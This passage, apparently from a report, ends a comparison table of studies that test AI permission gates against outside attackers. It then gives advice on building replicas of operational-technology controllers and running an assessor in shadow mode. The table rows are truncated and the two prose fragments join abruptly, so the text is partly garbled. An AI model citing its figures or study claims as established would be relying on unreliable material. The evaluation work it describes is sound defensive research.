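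| Anthropic | Yes, for dangerous commands | No | Mainly misses | Outside testers with two sets of attacks | 1,053 testers, with no attack under way |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |

No published study appears to meet all these conditions. Of the earlier experiments that Nyberg and colleagues reviewed, the closest to operational technology connected a digital measurement system to four computers, but it had no ordinary users to cause false alerts.

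If engineers build the replica from the inventory, it will lack the same links as the dependency graph, and the assessor will score well despite missing them. They should instead copy the settings of the real controllers, and restart those controllers during planned maintenance while a technician watches the thermometer. For frequent responses such as (a), the base can also run the assessor on its live network without letting it stop or release anything, then compare each forecast with what happened when people acted.
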